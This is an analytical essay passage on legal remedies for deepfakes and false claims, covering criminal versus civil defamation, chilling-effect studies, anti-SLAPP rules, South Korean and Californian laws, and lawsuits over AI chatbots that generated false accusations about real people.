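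The case also shows how little control a civil party has. The father asked to do community work instead of standing trial, and a judge agreed. L'Unione Sarda's *Hard video with the face of Prime Minister Meloni* reports that he was to work for an association for blind people for four months, after which the court could declare the offence extinguished. The trial continued only against the son, so it can't end in the public finding against both men that Meloni had sought.

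*Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the prosecutor asked the court to sentence the son to two months in prison. The judge is due to give her verdict in January 2027, more than six years after the videos appeared. Italy's deepfake offence carries a minimum of a year in prison, but it can't apply because it did not exist in 2020.

An ordinary victim could use the same procedure, but the police might put less effort into her complaint than into a politician's. She would also have to decide whether to answer questions about the videos in court. At Meloni's hearing, the defence lawyer brought up similar videos of other celebrities, which led to a sharp exchange. The prime minister could use the exchange to argue for tougher penalties, but a student might just find such an exchange humiliating.

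### Privacy, control and proof

Victims who want public vindication may have to give up some privacy. The company director falsely shown shouting racist abuse in a video needs customers and colleagues to hear that it is fake, and a published judgment that names him is a good way to tell them. But Anna may want as few people as possible to know that the picture exists, even if they also learn that it is fake. British Columbia's rule suits both of them, because the tribunal bans publication of an applicant's name by default but an adult can ask it not to.

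Control over a case can burden victims as well as benefit them. In a prosecution, the state may drop a case that the victim wants to continue, and English figures show that many victims withdraw. In British Columbia, the victim decides whether to go on, but she also has to do the work. TR had to monitor an account that kept posting a degrading picture of her, report each post, deliver the order and prove that X had received it. If a public body delivered orders and checked compliance, the victim would stay in charge without having to look at the picture again.

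Fast removal can also make the other remedies harder to get. TR had reported some posts to X in early April, but by the time of the decision the links no longer worked and she had no screenshots. Regehr couldn't tell whether those posts had contained the image, so he counted X's delay from a later date. Anna could have the same problem if a platform deletes Tom's post within 48 hours and she later wants to sue him. Before she requests removal, she should save the post's address, the account name, the date and a screenshot. A law could spare victims this problem by requiring platforms to keep a sealed record of what they remove and who posted it, long enough for the police or a court to ask for it.

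## Which kind of liability silences more lawful speech?

Laws that punish fakes or get them removed can also discourage lawful speech. Human rights courts see prison as the greater danger and reject it for most defamation. But in England, where libel is no longer a crime, journalists still drop stories because they can't afford to defend them in court. No published study appears to have compared criminal and civil threats with all else equal, so the comparison rests on several weaker kinds of evidence.

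### Measuring what nobody said

There is very little large-scale research on chilling effects in online political discussion, according to *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a case study of Hong Kong's national security law. One reason is that nobody records the articles editors dropped or the videos people decided not to post.

Court records can be a misleading measure of how much speech the law silences. As Salazar Rebolledo (2019) points out in *Aliados estratégicos y los límites de la censura*, a country may convict no journalists of defamation either because they are free to criticise the government or because they are too frightened to try. Civil threats are even harder to count, because most end before anyone files a claim. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales*, which reports research from 2013, puts the number of formal defamation actions at London's Royal Courts of Justice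 below 200 a year, many of them unrelated to journalism or blogging.

Researchers therefore have to estimate what people would have said under a different law. Suppose newspapers in a state with a harsh defamation law publish seven articles a month about corrupt officials, and similar newspapers in a state with a mild law publish ten. The harsh law may have prevented three articles, but the first state may also have less corruption, or its governor may punish critical newspapers in other ways, such as withdrawing government advertising. Some of the missing articles might also have been false, and defamation law is meant to prevent those.

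### Defamation law and the Mexican press

Mexico's states have had very different defamation laws, which makes them useful for this comparison. In *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, Stanig (2015) analysed a sample of local newspapers and found that they gave significantly less attention to corruption among public officials in states with more repressive laws. Salazar Rebolledo puts the effect at up to one fewer critical article a day in states with longer prison terms for defamation.

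Stanig also tried to rule out other explanations with instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in the harshness of state laws that are explained by a factor assumed to be connected with newspaper coverage only through the law. The results supported the view that the laws caused the silence, but nobody can fully test that assumption.

Salazar Rebolledo objects that Stanig measured the penalties written in the criminal codes, not whether courts imposed them. She counted convictions instead, and compared them with 1,217 headlines from the two best-selling newspapers in each of Mexico's 31 states between 2011 and 2013. The country had abolished defamation as a federal crime in 2007, but many states had kept it. About 14 per cent of the headlines criticised the state's government, its policies or conditions there.

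States with many convictions did not generally have fewer critical headlines, except for Nayarit, which convicted about 20 people a year and had no critical headlines in the sample. But in states that lacked a fairly independent judiciary, an opposition-controlled congress, or both, each additional conviction was associated with a fall of about 11 per cent in the odds that a headline was critical. After ten convictions, the modelled chance of a critical headline was 7 per cent in those states and 15 per cent in states that had both, where convictions had no significant effect.

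Her explanation is that newspapers can take more risks when judges may rule in their favour and opposition politicians may publicise their case or try to repeal the law. If she is right, the same deepfake offence could do little damage to journalism in one country and a lot in another. However, the conviction figures include people who weren't journalists, and governors who control the courts may have other ways to influence the press. Neither Mexican study compared criminal defamation with civil liability.

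*Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (Swami, Romero and Wibbels, 2024) covered more countries and found less sign of a chilling effect from restrictive laws. It used a language model to classify more than 110 million news articles from 62 developing countries. In 15 countries where a new law had caused a large drop in press freedom, it found no clear change in corruption coverage over the 18 months before and after the law. Corruption coverage consistently fell in four other countries, where the drop in press freedom came from changes to the bodies that regulate the media, such as a new chairman or board.

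Swami and colleagues suggest that newspapers may adjust to a law while parliament is still debating it, which would hide its effect. Governments can change a regulator faster, and the four governments studied did so when corruption was taking up a growing share of the news. Coverage might have fallen from such a peak anyway, so these four countries are weak evidence that regulators chill more speech than laws do. But the finding is a reason to watch deepfake laws that give a government agency power over what the media publish, even if the penalties are civil.

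### A legal notice or a criminal law?

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) is the survey that comes closest to comparing criminal and civil liability. Penney asked 1,212 American internet users in 2014 how they would react to several situations. In one, the government passed a vague law that made it a crime to harass or intimidate people online. In another, a private party sent the respondent a legal threat, modelled on an American copyright notice, about something they had posted.

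| Situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal notice | – | 76% |
| Vague criminal law | 39% | 69% |

In the first column, the civil threat silences nearly twice as many people as the criminal law, but the notice was addressed to the respondent, while the criminal law applied to everyone. A police letter about a particular post might well have frightened people more than either. The friend's notice is a fairer comparison with the criminal law because neither is aimed at the respondent, and they differ by only seven percentage points.

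Only 34 per cent of respondents said they would challenge a notice they thought was mistaken, while 36 per cent said they would not and the rest didn't know. Among those who would not or weren't sure, 81 per cent gave the possible cost as a reason. So under any law that lets a person demand the removal of a supposed deepfake, someone who posted a lawful video may not contest a mistaken demand.

Penney also found signs that the harassment law might make women more willing to share things they had made, so a study that counts only the people a law silences may overstate the law's overall harm to speech. But all of these answers were predictions about hypothetical situations, and people may react differently to a real letter. In a later book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney puts more weight on conformity as an explanation. If people fall silent partly to fit in, softening the penalties will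 not bring back all of the lost speech.

A better test would be to give journalists the same draft story and tell each one, at random, that its subject had gone to the police, had threatened to sue for a stated sum, or had done nothing. Their decisions to publish, cut or drop the story would show how much each threat mattered. The test could also use both true and false stories, to separate the chilling effect from the deterrence that the law intends.

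### Why human rights courts reject prison

Human rights judges have addressed this question without experimental evidence. *Cumpănă and Mazăre v. Romania* (2004) involved two newspaper journalists who had accused a former deputy mayor and a council lawyer of arranging an illegal contract to tow badly parked cars. A Romanian court sentenced them to seven months in prison and banned them from working as journalists for a year. They never served the prison sentence because the president pardoned them.

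The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Romania could convict the two men, because they had not backed up a serious accusation, but it held that the sentence violated their freedom of expression. It said prison for a press offence is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. It reasoned that the fear of prison discourages other journalists from investigating, and that the pardon did not remove that fear.

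The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights reached a similar result in *Konaté v. Burkina Faso* (2014). Issa Konaté, the editor of a weekly newspaper, had spent a year in prison for articles accusing a state prosecutor of corruption. The national courts had also suspended his newspaper for six months and ordered him to pay a fine, damages and costs. The African Court held that imprisoning him for defamation violated his freedom of expression and that the other sanctions were excessive. Four of the ten judges thought defamation should not be a crime, but the majority left states free to impose proportionate criminal penalties.

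The main argument for treating prison differently is that journalists can be arrested and detained before any verdict. *Weaponising the Law*, a survey of legal attacks on the media, notes that human rights bodies think criminal defamation laws can have a profound chilling effect merely by existing, since journalists live with that threat. A newspaper can also protect its reporter from damages, by paying them or insuring against them, but not from a prison sentence.

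Both rulings concerned journalists who had written about public officials, so they do not rule out prison for every deepfake. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a dating advertisement with sexual content in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from identifying the person. The European Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life, because a case this serious called for an effective criminal investigation. A sexual deepfake of a classmate is much closer to that advertisement than to an article about a towing contract. A fake video of a minister taking a bribe is harder to classify, especially if whoever published it thought it was real.

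Human rights law also limits the damages civil courts can award. In 1995, in *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that an English libel award of £1.5 million violated the defendant's freedom of expression.

### Is civil law milder?

English journalists still worry about defamation, even though England has abolished criminal libel. In 2023 researchers at the University of Sheffield interviewed 31 journalists and editors, four media lawyers and 14 other experts. *Self-censorship on the rise*, an article about their study, reports that 19 of the journalists brought up defamation without being asked, as did all four lawyers. They mostly blamed the cost of a case and the rule that a publisher must prove that a statement is true.

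One lawyer estimated that a straightforward libel case in Italy, where defamation is still a crime, costs about €50,000 up to the end of the first trial. A reasonably straightforward one in Britain could cost the publisher £1 million in its own legal fees, before any damages or the other side's costs. If an editor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a story will lead to a lawsuit, the expected cost of defending it on these figures is £50,000 in Britain and €2,500 in Italy, even if she is certain to win. In England the losing side usually has to repay part of the winner's costs, but she has to pay her own lawyers first.

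Claimants can use the cost of defending a civil case to keep a story from being published. In 2023 Schools Week, a British education newspaper, planned to report a consulting firm's daily rates, which had appeared by mistake on a government website. The firm threatened to seek an injunction. Fighting it would probably have cost more than £100,000 whatever the outcome, and the newspaper never ran the story. An experienced editor told the researchers that a single stern letter is often enough to get an apology from a local newspaper that can't afford lawyers. The interviews show that newspapers drop stories without any threat of prison, though not how often.

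Where both criminal and civil action are possible, people who want to stop a story can choose whichever suits them. In *A gathering storm*, a report for the campaign group Index on Censorship, Ní Mhainín (2020) writes that journalists in Austria often receive letters threatening legal action. The letters mostly rely on criminal defamation. Austrian courts had not sent a journalist to prison for it, but the threat of prison can still be useful to someone trying to stop a story. Ní Mhainín also describes the civil code, which allows substantial damages, as particularly open to abuse.

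The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that politicians and businesses in Mexico also sue journalists for "moral damage", a civil wrong that covers harm to feelings, honour and reputation. Changes to a Mexico City law have also allowed heavier fines against the press. CPJ's *Female politicians use meritless lawsuits to censor journalists in Mexico, lawyer says* (2025) describes the more recent case of Héctor de Mauleón, a columnist who mentioned corruption allegations against a relative of Tania Contreras, a candidate for judge. Two weeks after the column, and about two weeks before the vote, the state's electoral authority ordered him to take it down and stop linking her to criminals. She also sued him. An order like this can suppress information when voters need it, even if the journalist eventually wins.

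Civil law has some advantages for speakers. The police don't search a reporter's home or seize her phone in an ordinary libel case, so her sources are safer. She also won't have a criminal record if she loses. But no public prosecutor screens civil suits, so anyone with enough money can file a weak one.

### Rules against abusive lawsuits

Lawyers call a lawsuit meant to silence a critic a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. The claimant doesn't need to win, because the legal costs and delay hurt the critic whatever the outcome. Many American states have passed laws that let a defendant ask a judge to dismiss such a case early and make the claimant pay the defendant's legal costs. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in March 2026 that South Dakota had become the sixteenth state to adopt a version of a model anti-SLAPP law.

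States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can use them to measure how much speech civil liability suppresses. In *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, Chen, Li and colleagues compared companies whose home states had passed one with companies elsewhere. After a law passed, media coverage of companies in that state became more negative, and their share prices became less likely to crash. Crashes can happen when bad news that managers have hidden comes out all at once. The fall in crashes suggests that at least some of the additional negative coverage was accurate, which a count of critical articles could not show.

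Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, argues that the economic effects of abusive lawsuits are narrower than people often claim. In his model, the claimant wants to protect a separate project, such as a property development that local critics might block. This would make silencing lawsuits common in some disputes and rare in others. The model doesn't fit a politician who wants to hide an affair quite as well, unless winning the next election counts as the project.

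The European Union's 2024 directive on abusive lawsuits lets defendants seek early dismissal of plainly unfounded claims, but only in civil cases with a cross-border element. A politician in a country where defamation is a crime can still file a criminal complaint against a local journalist. The British rules on such lawsuits, passed in 2023, cover only reporting on economic crime.

Early dismissal may work badly when somebody claims that a genuine video is a deepfake. If a newspaper publishes a real video of a minister taking a bribe and the minister sues, the judge may need expert evidence on whether the video is authentic. By the time the court has heard that evidence, the newspaper will have paid for much of the defence that early dismissal was supposed to spare it.

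### South Korea's fivefold damages

South Korea made civil liability much harsher with a law that took effect on 7 July 2026. Courts can now order news organisations and large social media channels to pay up to five times a claimant's proven losses if they spread illegal, false or manipulated information to cause harm or make a profit. Kim (2026), in *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*, explains that the media regulator can also fine people up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) if they distribute information more than twice after a court has found it false or manipulated. Platforms with more than a million daily users must respond to reports of such material with measures such as removing it or suspending accounts.

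The reform also raised fines for criminal defamation, so the new damages add to criminal penalties rather than replace them. Parliament had separately received the bills to abolish or narrow the offence of defaming someone with a true statement. If it passes them, South Korean criminal law will become milder just as the civil law has become harsher. The two changes may also interact, because the new damages cover "illegal" as well as false information, and a true statement can be illegal in South Korea as long as true statements can count as criminal defamation.

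The governing Democratic Party passed the law in December 2025 while the conservative opposition boycotted the vote. Its supporters argue that false information threatens democracy by fuelling division and hate speech. President Lee Jae Myung had voiced concern about online discussion after his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, briefly imposed martial law in 2024. Park (2026), in *The fine line between policing facts and silencing critics*, welcomes the law because deepfakes and altered clips have spread faster than fact-checkers can correct them, but wants the authorities to apply it carefully.

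As Kim reports, journalists' and civil liberties groups object that the law doesn't clearly define what it forbids and has too few safeguards for the media. They fear it will discourage critical reporting on officials, politicians and large companies. The Journalists Association of Korea expects an "unavoidable chilling effect" from the mere prospect of repeated claims for large sums.

In Bar-Gill and Hamdani's example, a newspaper has a story about a politician that is probably true, but drops it if it expects to owe more than about $357,000 should the story prove false. The politician's loss would be $150,000, so fivefold damages could reach $750,000. An honest newspaper should owe only the ordinary $150,000, because it did not mean to cause harm. But if it thinks a court is more than about 35 per cent likely to impose the full fivefold sum, its expected payment passes $357,000 and it drops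 the story.

The words "make a profit" could make that chance higher than the law's supporters intend. Nearly all commercial newspapers publish stories to make money, so the phrase will hardly limit the law if judges read it literally. If they apply it only to people who knew the material was false, the law will cover a channel that earns advertising revenue from invented scandals but not a publisher that makes an honest mistake.

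The platform duty could suppress lawful speech without any court case. A company that receives a report about a video often can't tell whether the video is genuine, and it loses very little by deleting one user's post. The regulator's fine has a better safeguard because it applies only after a court has ruled on the information. But a journalist who thinks the court was wrong would risk the fine by repeating the story.

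No court appears to have awarded fivefold damages yet, which is unsurprising after five months. Stanig's method could eventually measure the law's effect. Researchers could compare how often large news organisations and channels reported on official misconduct before and after July 2026, using channels too small for the law to cover as a comparison group.

### California's election deepfake laws

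California passed two laws against deceptive election content in 2024, neither of which relied on prison sentences. Federal judge John Mendez blocked both, for different reasons.

The first, AB 2839, targeted people who share such content. It banned the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive content" in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. Recipients could sue the distributor for damages, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, challenged the law. He had used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of one of her campaign advertisements.

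In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), California argued that its law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and that it protected parody and satire. The law protected them only if the video carried a label at least as large as the largest other text on screen, and Judge Mendez found that this label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. He also objected that the law covered content merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, while defamation requires damage to someone's reputation.

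Mendez first blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled against it again in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but thought the state had to use less restrictive means, such as letting people answer false speech with true speech. "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content," he wrote in the second ruling (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The law failed even though it was civil, because a cartoonist who fears being sued by any viewer may keep quiet just like one who fears arrest.

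The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or remove deceptive election content. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*, notes that platforms had to accept removal requests from anyone, except for content with the required label. Mendez struck the law down under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Adams (2025), in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*, reports that Mendez declined to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

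The distinction matters to other lawmakers because Congress could change Section 230 to allow state laws like AB 2655, but it could not make AB 2839 valid, since an ordinary statute can't override the Constitution. Goldman, a law professor, thought AB 2655 had many of the same constitutional faults as AB 2839, so removing the Section 230 obstacle might only lead to a free speech ruling against it. California has appealed. By March 2026 both sides had filed their main arguments, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page published by Kohls's lawyers.

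Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. It covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, partly because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so had little reason to fear prosecution. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Still, for this one satirist, a narrowly defined criminal law was less of a threat than a broadly defined civil law.

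### Exceptions for satire, reporting and labelled fakes

An exception for labelled fakes makes sense in a law against deception, because a viewer who has read the label is unlikely to be deceived. The exception has to allow a label that leaves the work intact, such as a line in the caption or a few seconds at the start. California's rule in effect let Kohls publish his parody only with a label that covered it. Someone who labels a video should not be liable if a stranger reposts it without the label. The exception would be a mistake in a law against sexual deepfakes, because Tom's picture of Anna harms her whether or not he labels it.

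Satire needs some protection even without a label, because announcing a joke can spoil it. Judges could apply Minnesota's test of whether a reasonable viewer would take the video for a genuine recording, instead of deciding whether it is good satire. This would protect a video of a minister riding a dragon but not a realistic one of her accepting a bribe, even if its maker says afterwards that he was joking. Some clever satire falls between these examples and would remain at risk. Denmark's proposed exemption covers satire but not dangerous misinformation, which would leave satirists less sure whether their work is protected than under this test.

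Journalists need protection in two situations. A journalist who shows a fake in order to expose it is helping viewers, and the law can protect her if she makes clear that it is fake. An editor who publishes a leaked video she believes is real is harder to protect. An exception for people who made reasonable checks would protect her better than one that requires the video to be genuine, because she can document her checks before publishing but may never be able to prove where the video came from. If the video turns out to be fake, the person in it would receive less compensation under this exception, but a court could still order the editor to publish a correction.

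How much these exceptions help depends on who has to prove them and when. Even with a perfect defence, Schools Week would have faced a bill of more than £100,000 to establish it. An exception protects a small publisher better if the claimant has to show at the start of the case that it does not apply, and has to pay the publisher's costs if he can't.

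## Who is liable when an AI system itself makes a false claim about someone?

The laws discussed so far apply to people who choose to make or share a fake, but an AI system can also generate a false claim about a real person that nobody chose to make. German courts have held the companies behind two such systems directly responsible and ordered them to stop. In the United States, OpenAI won an early case in 2025 and two judges let claims against Google go ahead in 2026, but no court is known to have awarded damages.

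Suppose an employer asks a chatbot who Anna is, and it falsely answers that a court convicted her of fraud. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. In the text it learned from, phrases like "convicted of fraud" often follow a person's name, so it can produce such a sentence without any source. Researchers call this a hallucination. Nobody at the chatbot's company wrote the sentence or read it before the employer did, and the employer only asked a neutral question.

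Few victims have sued. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine such claims in US courts by June 2026. The table shows the latest known step in the main cases, including some from Germany and Norway.

| Case | False claim | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host was accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
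| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A solar company settled a fraud case with the state | Dispute over which court should hear it, July 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author is serving a life sentence for murder | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
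| Campact v. xAI | A campaign group receives federal money | Provisional order against xAI, September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google | The publishers run subscription scams | Provisional order against Google, May 2026 |
| Norwegian data protection complaint | A man murdered two of his sons | Complaint to the regulator, March 2025 |

### Is generated text a statement of fact?

AI companies argue that users don't read generated text as fact, so it can't be defamatory. This argument helped OpenAI defeat a defamation lawsuit by Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and the answer wrongly stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.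 He had seen ChatGPT invent things before. AEI, an American think tank, adds that messages in the chat had warned him that ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the relevant period. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it.

An employer who looks up Anna may know much less about chatbots than Riehl did. But Google has made a broader version of the argument about AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued after these summaries allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports Google's reply that ordinary users would not believe the summaries convey facts, because they come with disclaimers. If courts accept this, a company could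 avoid almost all liability for defamation by adding a short disclaimer.

A warning that AI "may include mistakes" is much weaker than a label on a deepfake, which identifies a particular picture as fake. The employer can't tell from the warning which sentence is wrong, and if most of the summaries he reads are accurate, he has good reason to believe the one about Anna.

American judges have not yet ruled on the broader argument. In Keene's case, Judge Thomas Durkin treated whether a disclaimer appeared at all as a disputed question, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report based on court filings. LG Hamburg (2025), a German regional court, rejected a similar idea about Grok, X's chatbot. It reasoned that users don't discount Grok's posts just because an AI writes them, and would give them particular weight because Grok had described its own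 statements as based on facts.

### Who publishes it, and to whom?

A statement is defamatory only if it reaches someone other than the victim. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a tool, not a publisher. That would leave the user responsible for what the tool produces. But the employer who asked about Anna didn't supply the accusation, and he might not repeat it to anyone. Cason let the case continue without explaining why, and later decided it on other grounds.

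Victims also have difficulty proving who saw a claim, because a chatbot may give each user a different answer in private, whereas everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same article. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, listed 22 false statements by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. To show that people had seen such statements, he relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the system unreliable and then rely on its figure.

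In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) allowed the allegation because she had to decide only whether it was possible, not whether it was probable. Starbuck also said that two people had approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI, and his lawyer accepted that he would later have to identify them. The case can now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Any records Google keeps of what its AI tells users would be much better evidence than the AI's own count.

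### Whose fault is it?

A private individual suing in the United States usually has to prove at least carelessness. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm no matter how careful it was. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".

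Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller rivals might not. A better prepared claimant could propose a specific precaution, such as blocking any answer that accuses a named person of a crime unless the system has found a source. The court would then have to compare the cost of that precaution with the harm it would prevent, as courts do in other negligence cases.

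Public figures must prove knowing or reckless falsehood, which American lawyers call actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, Adams explains, the claimant must ultimately show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. It isn't enough to add up what different employees knew. This rule suits a newspaper, where an editor approved the article, but it is hard to say who at Google was responsible for one answer among billions.

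Victims try to solve this problem by telling the company about the error. Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement on his list dates from two days after the second letter. Google argued that he should have shown that the engineers responsible knew about the errors. Adams was not convinced that the legal department's knowledge was irrelevant, because managing an AI system is a team effort. A company that ignores such a letter is in a weaker position than OpenAI was against Walters, who never asked for a correction.

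Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence is that the AI "admitted" it. This is very weak evidence, because a language model can produce a confession as easily as any other text, especially in answer to leading questions. Adams declined to dismiss the allegation before discovery, though she called the theory "sensational". The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive, so her decision doesn't suggest that Starbuck will win.

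### What harm did it do?

Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, unsurprisingly, since the one person who read the claim didn't believe it. ABA Journal reported that he couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had not requested a correction or retraction. Tedone (2026) notes in *AI one year on* that the court gave three independent reasons for its decision. Walters lost on the meaning of the text, on fault and on damages, and the judgment is a poor guide to a case in which readers believed the claim and acted on it.

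Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have such a case. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had learned through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River can calculate the value of the cancelled contracts, and the customers can testify about why they left. If the court decides the company isn't a public figure, it may have to prove only carelessness.

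Wolf River sued in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July Wolf River asked to have it sent back, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. There appears to be no published ruling on whether Google is liable.

Most victims would find it harder to prove a loss. Starbuck relies mainly on emotional distress. He says he has received death threats and fears that somebody who believes the accusations will attack his family. Adams accepted this as enough for the case to continue.

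### Why criminal defamation fits poorly

Criminal defamation usually requires that the accused knew what they were alleging, and often that they knew it was false or meant to cause harm. A model has no intent that a criminal court would recognise, so a prosecutor would have to find a person with the required knowledge or intent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day about real people and that one answer in 10,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. Its engineers can be almost certain that it will falsely accuse about 1,000 people tomorrow, but they don't know who those people are or what the accusations will be, and they would prefer the number to be zero. Operating the chatbot may be careless, but it is very different from calling a particular person a fraudster while knowing that she is innocent.

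Prosecuting the company instead doesn't remove the problem. German criminal law doesn't apply to companies. Countries that do prosecute companies often require proof of what a senior manager knew, and senior managers are among the least likely to have seen a particular answer. If Anna sends the company proof that the claim is false, and an employee with the power to act decides to leave it up, a law like India's, under which reason to expect harm is enough, might apply. But it would still be difficult to show that the employee intended an answer the model hadn't yet generated.

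Criminal law fits some users better. If Tom gets a chatbot to write that Anna is a fraudster and posts the text online, he has chosen to publish it, and a prosecutor can treat him like anyone else who spreads a lie.

### Section 230 and the company's own words

Section 230, the federal law that overrode California's AB 2655, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If Tom writes on a forum that Anna is a fraudster, she can sue Tom but generally not the forum. Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

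If a forum's own chatbot invents an accusation, there is no human poster to sue. AI companies could still argue that their models only "remix" text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail if the victim can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It adds that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has observed. A reporter who invents a crime is still responsible for the claim, even though the words already existed.

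Volokh concludes that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. According to his post *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, who criticized the law student survey, is mostly persuaded that companies offering language models are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional platforms. This seems right for claims the AI made up entirely, but no appeals court has settled the question. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case relied on Section 230, so Adams did not have to consider it.

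Liability is harder to determine when an AI system summarizes a real document. The US financial regulator accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, but did not find fraud, and he settled the remaining claims without admitting anything. He is now suing Google and X because their AI tools allegedly reported that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud or deception. The Volokh Conspiracy compares this to ordinary libel claims against newspapers that overstate what a document contains.

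Section 230 would protect Google if it had merely displayed the regulator's press release. But Google's own AI allegedly introduced the error by reporting an accusation as a court ruling. The defence is stronger if the AI accurately repeats a false claim from a website. Even then, the victim could argue that the company helped to develop the information by choosing that claim and presenting it as the answer.

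### German orders to stop

The German claimants asked for less than the American ones and got it much faster. On 6 August 2025 Grok replied to an X user with a list of organisations it described as dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. Seven weeks later the Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI, Grok's developer, not to repeat the claim.

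LG Hamburg held that xAI had at least adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. Because the claim could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to produce evidence for it but offered none. The court did not ask whether anyone at xAI knew the claim was false or had been careless. The reasoning about adopting statements may not extend to a private chat, which a company does not post publicly.

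LG München I (2026) went further in a case about AI Overviews. Someone who searched for either of two Munich publishers together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got a summary saying that the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information, so it could be liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so the European rules that protect hosts and search engines did not apply.

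Each breach of either order can cost the company up to 250,000 euros. The Munich order also allows the court to detain Google's managers for up to six months if the company disobeys. As with contempt in the Rotondo case, prison would punish disobedience to a judge, so no one would have to prove what someone knew when the model produced the claim. The orders don't compensate the claimants, and they protect only those claimants, and only against the statements listed.

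### The Norwegian complaint

Data protection law offers another way to challenge a false claim without proving the elements of defamation. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The response also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

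The complaint relies on the European rule that personal data must be accurate. The complainant doesn't have to prove that anyone else read the story, that it harmed him or that OpenAI was careless. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. A fine would go to the state, so this route resembles Australia's civil penalties more than a lawsuit for damages.

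The accuracy rule may be hard to apply to a language model, which doesn't keep a separate file on each person to correct. The rule also protects only individuals. The two Munich publishers could not rely on data protection law because they are companies, and Wolf River would have had the same problem in Europe.

### Have the lawsuits changed the products?

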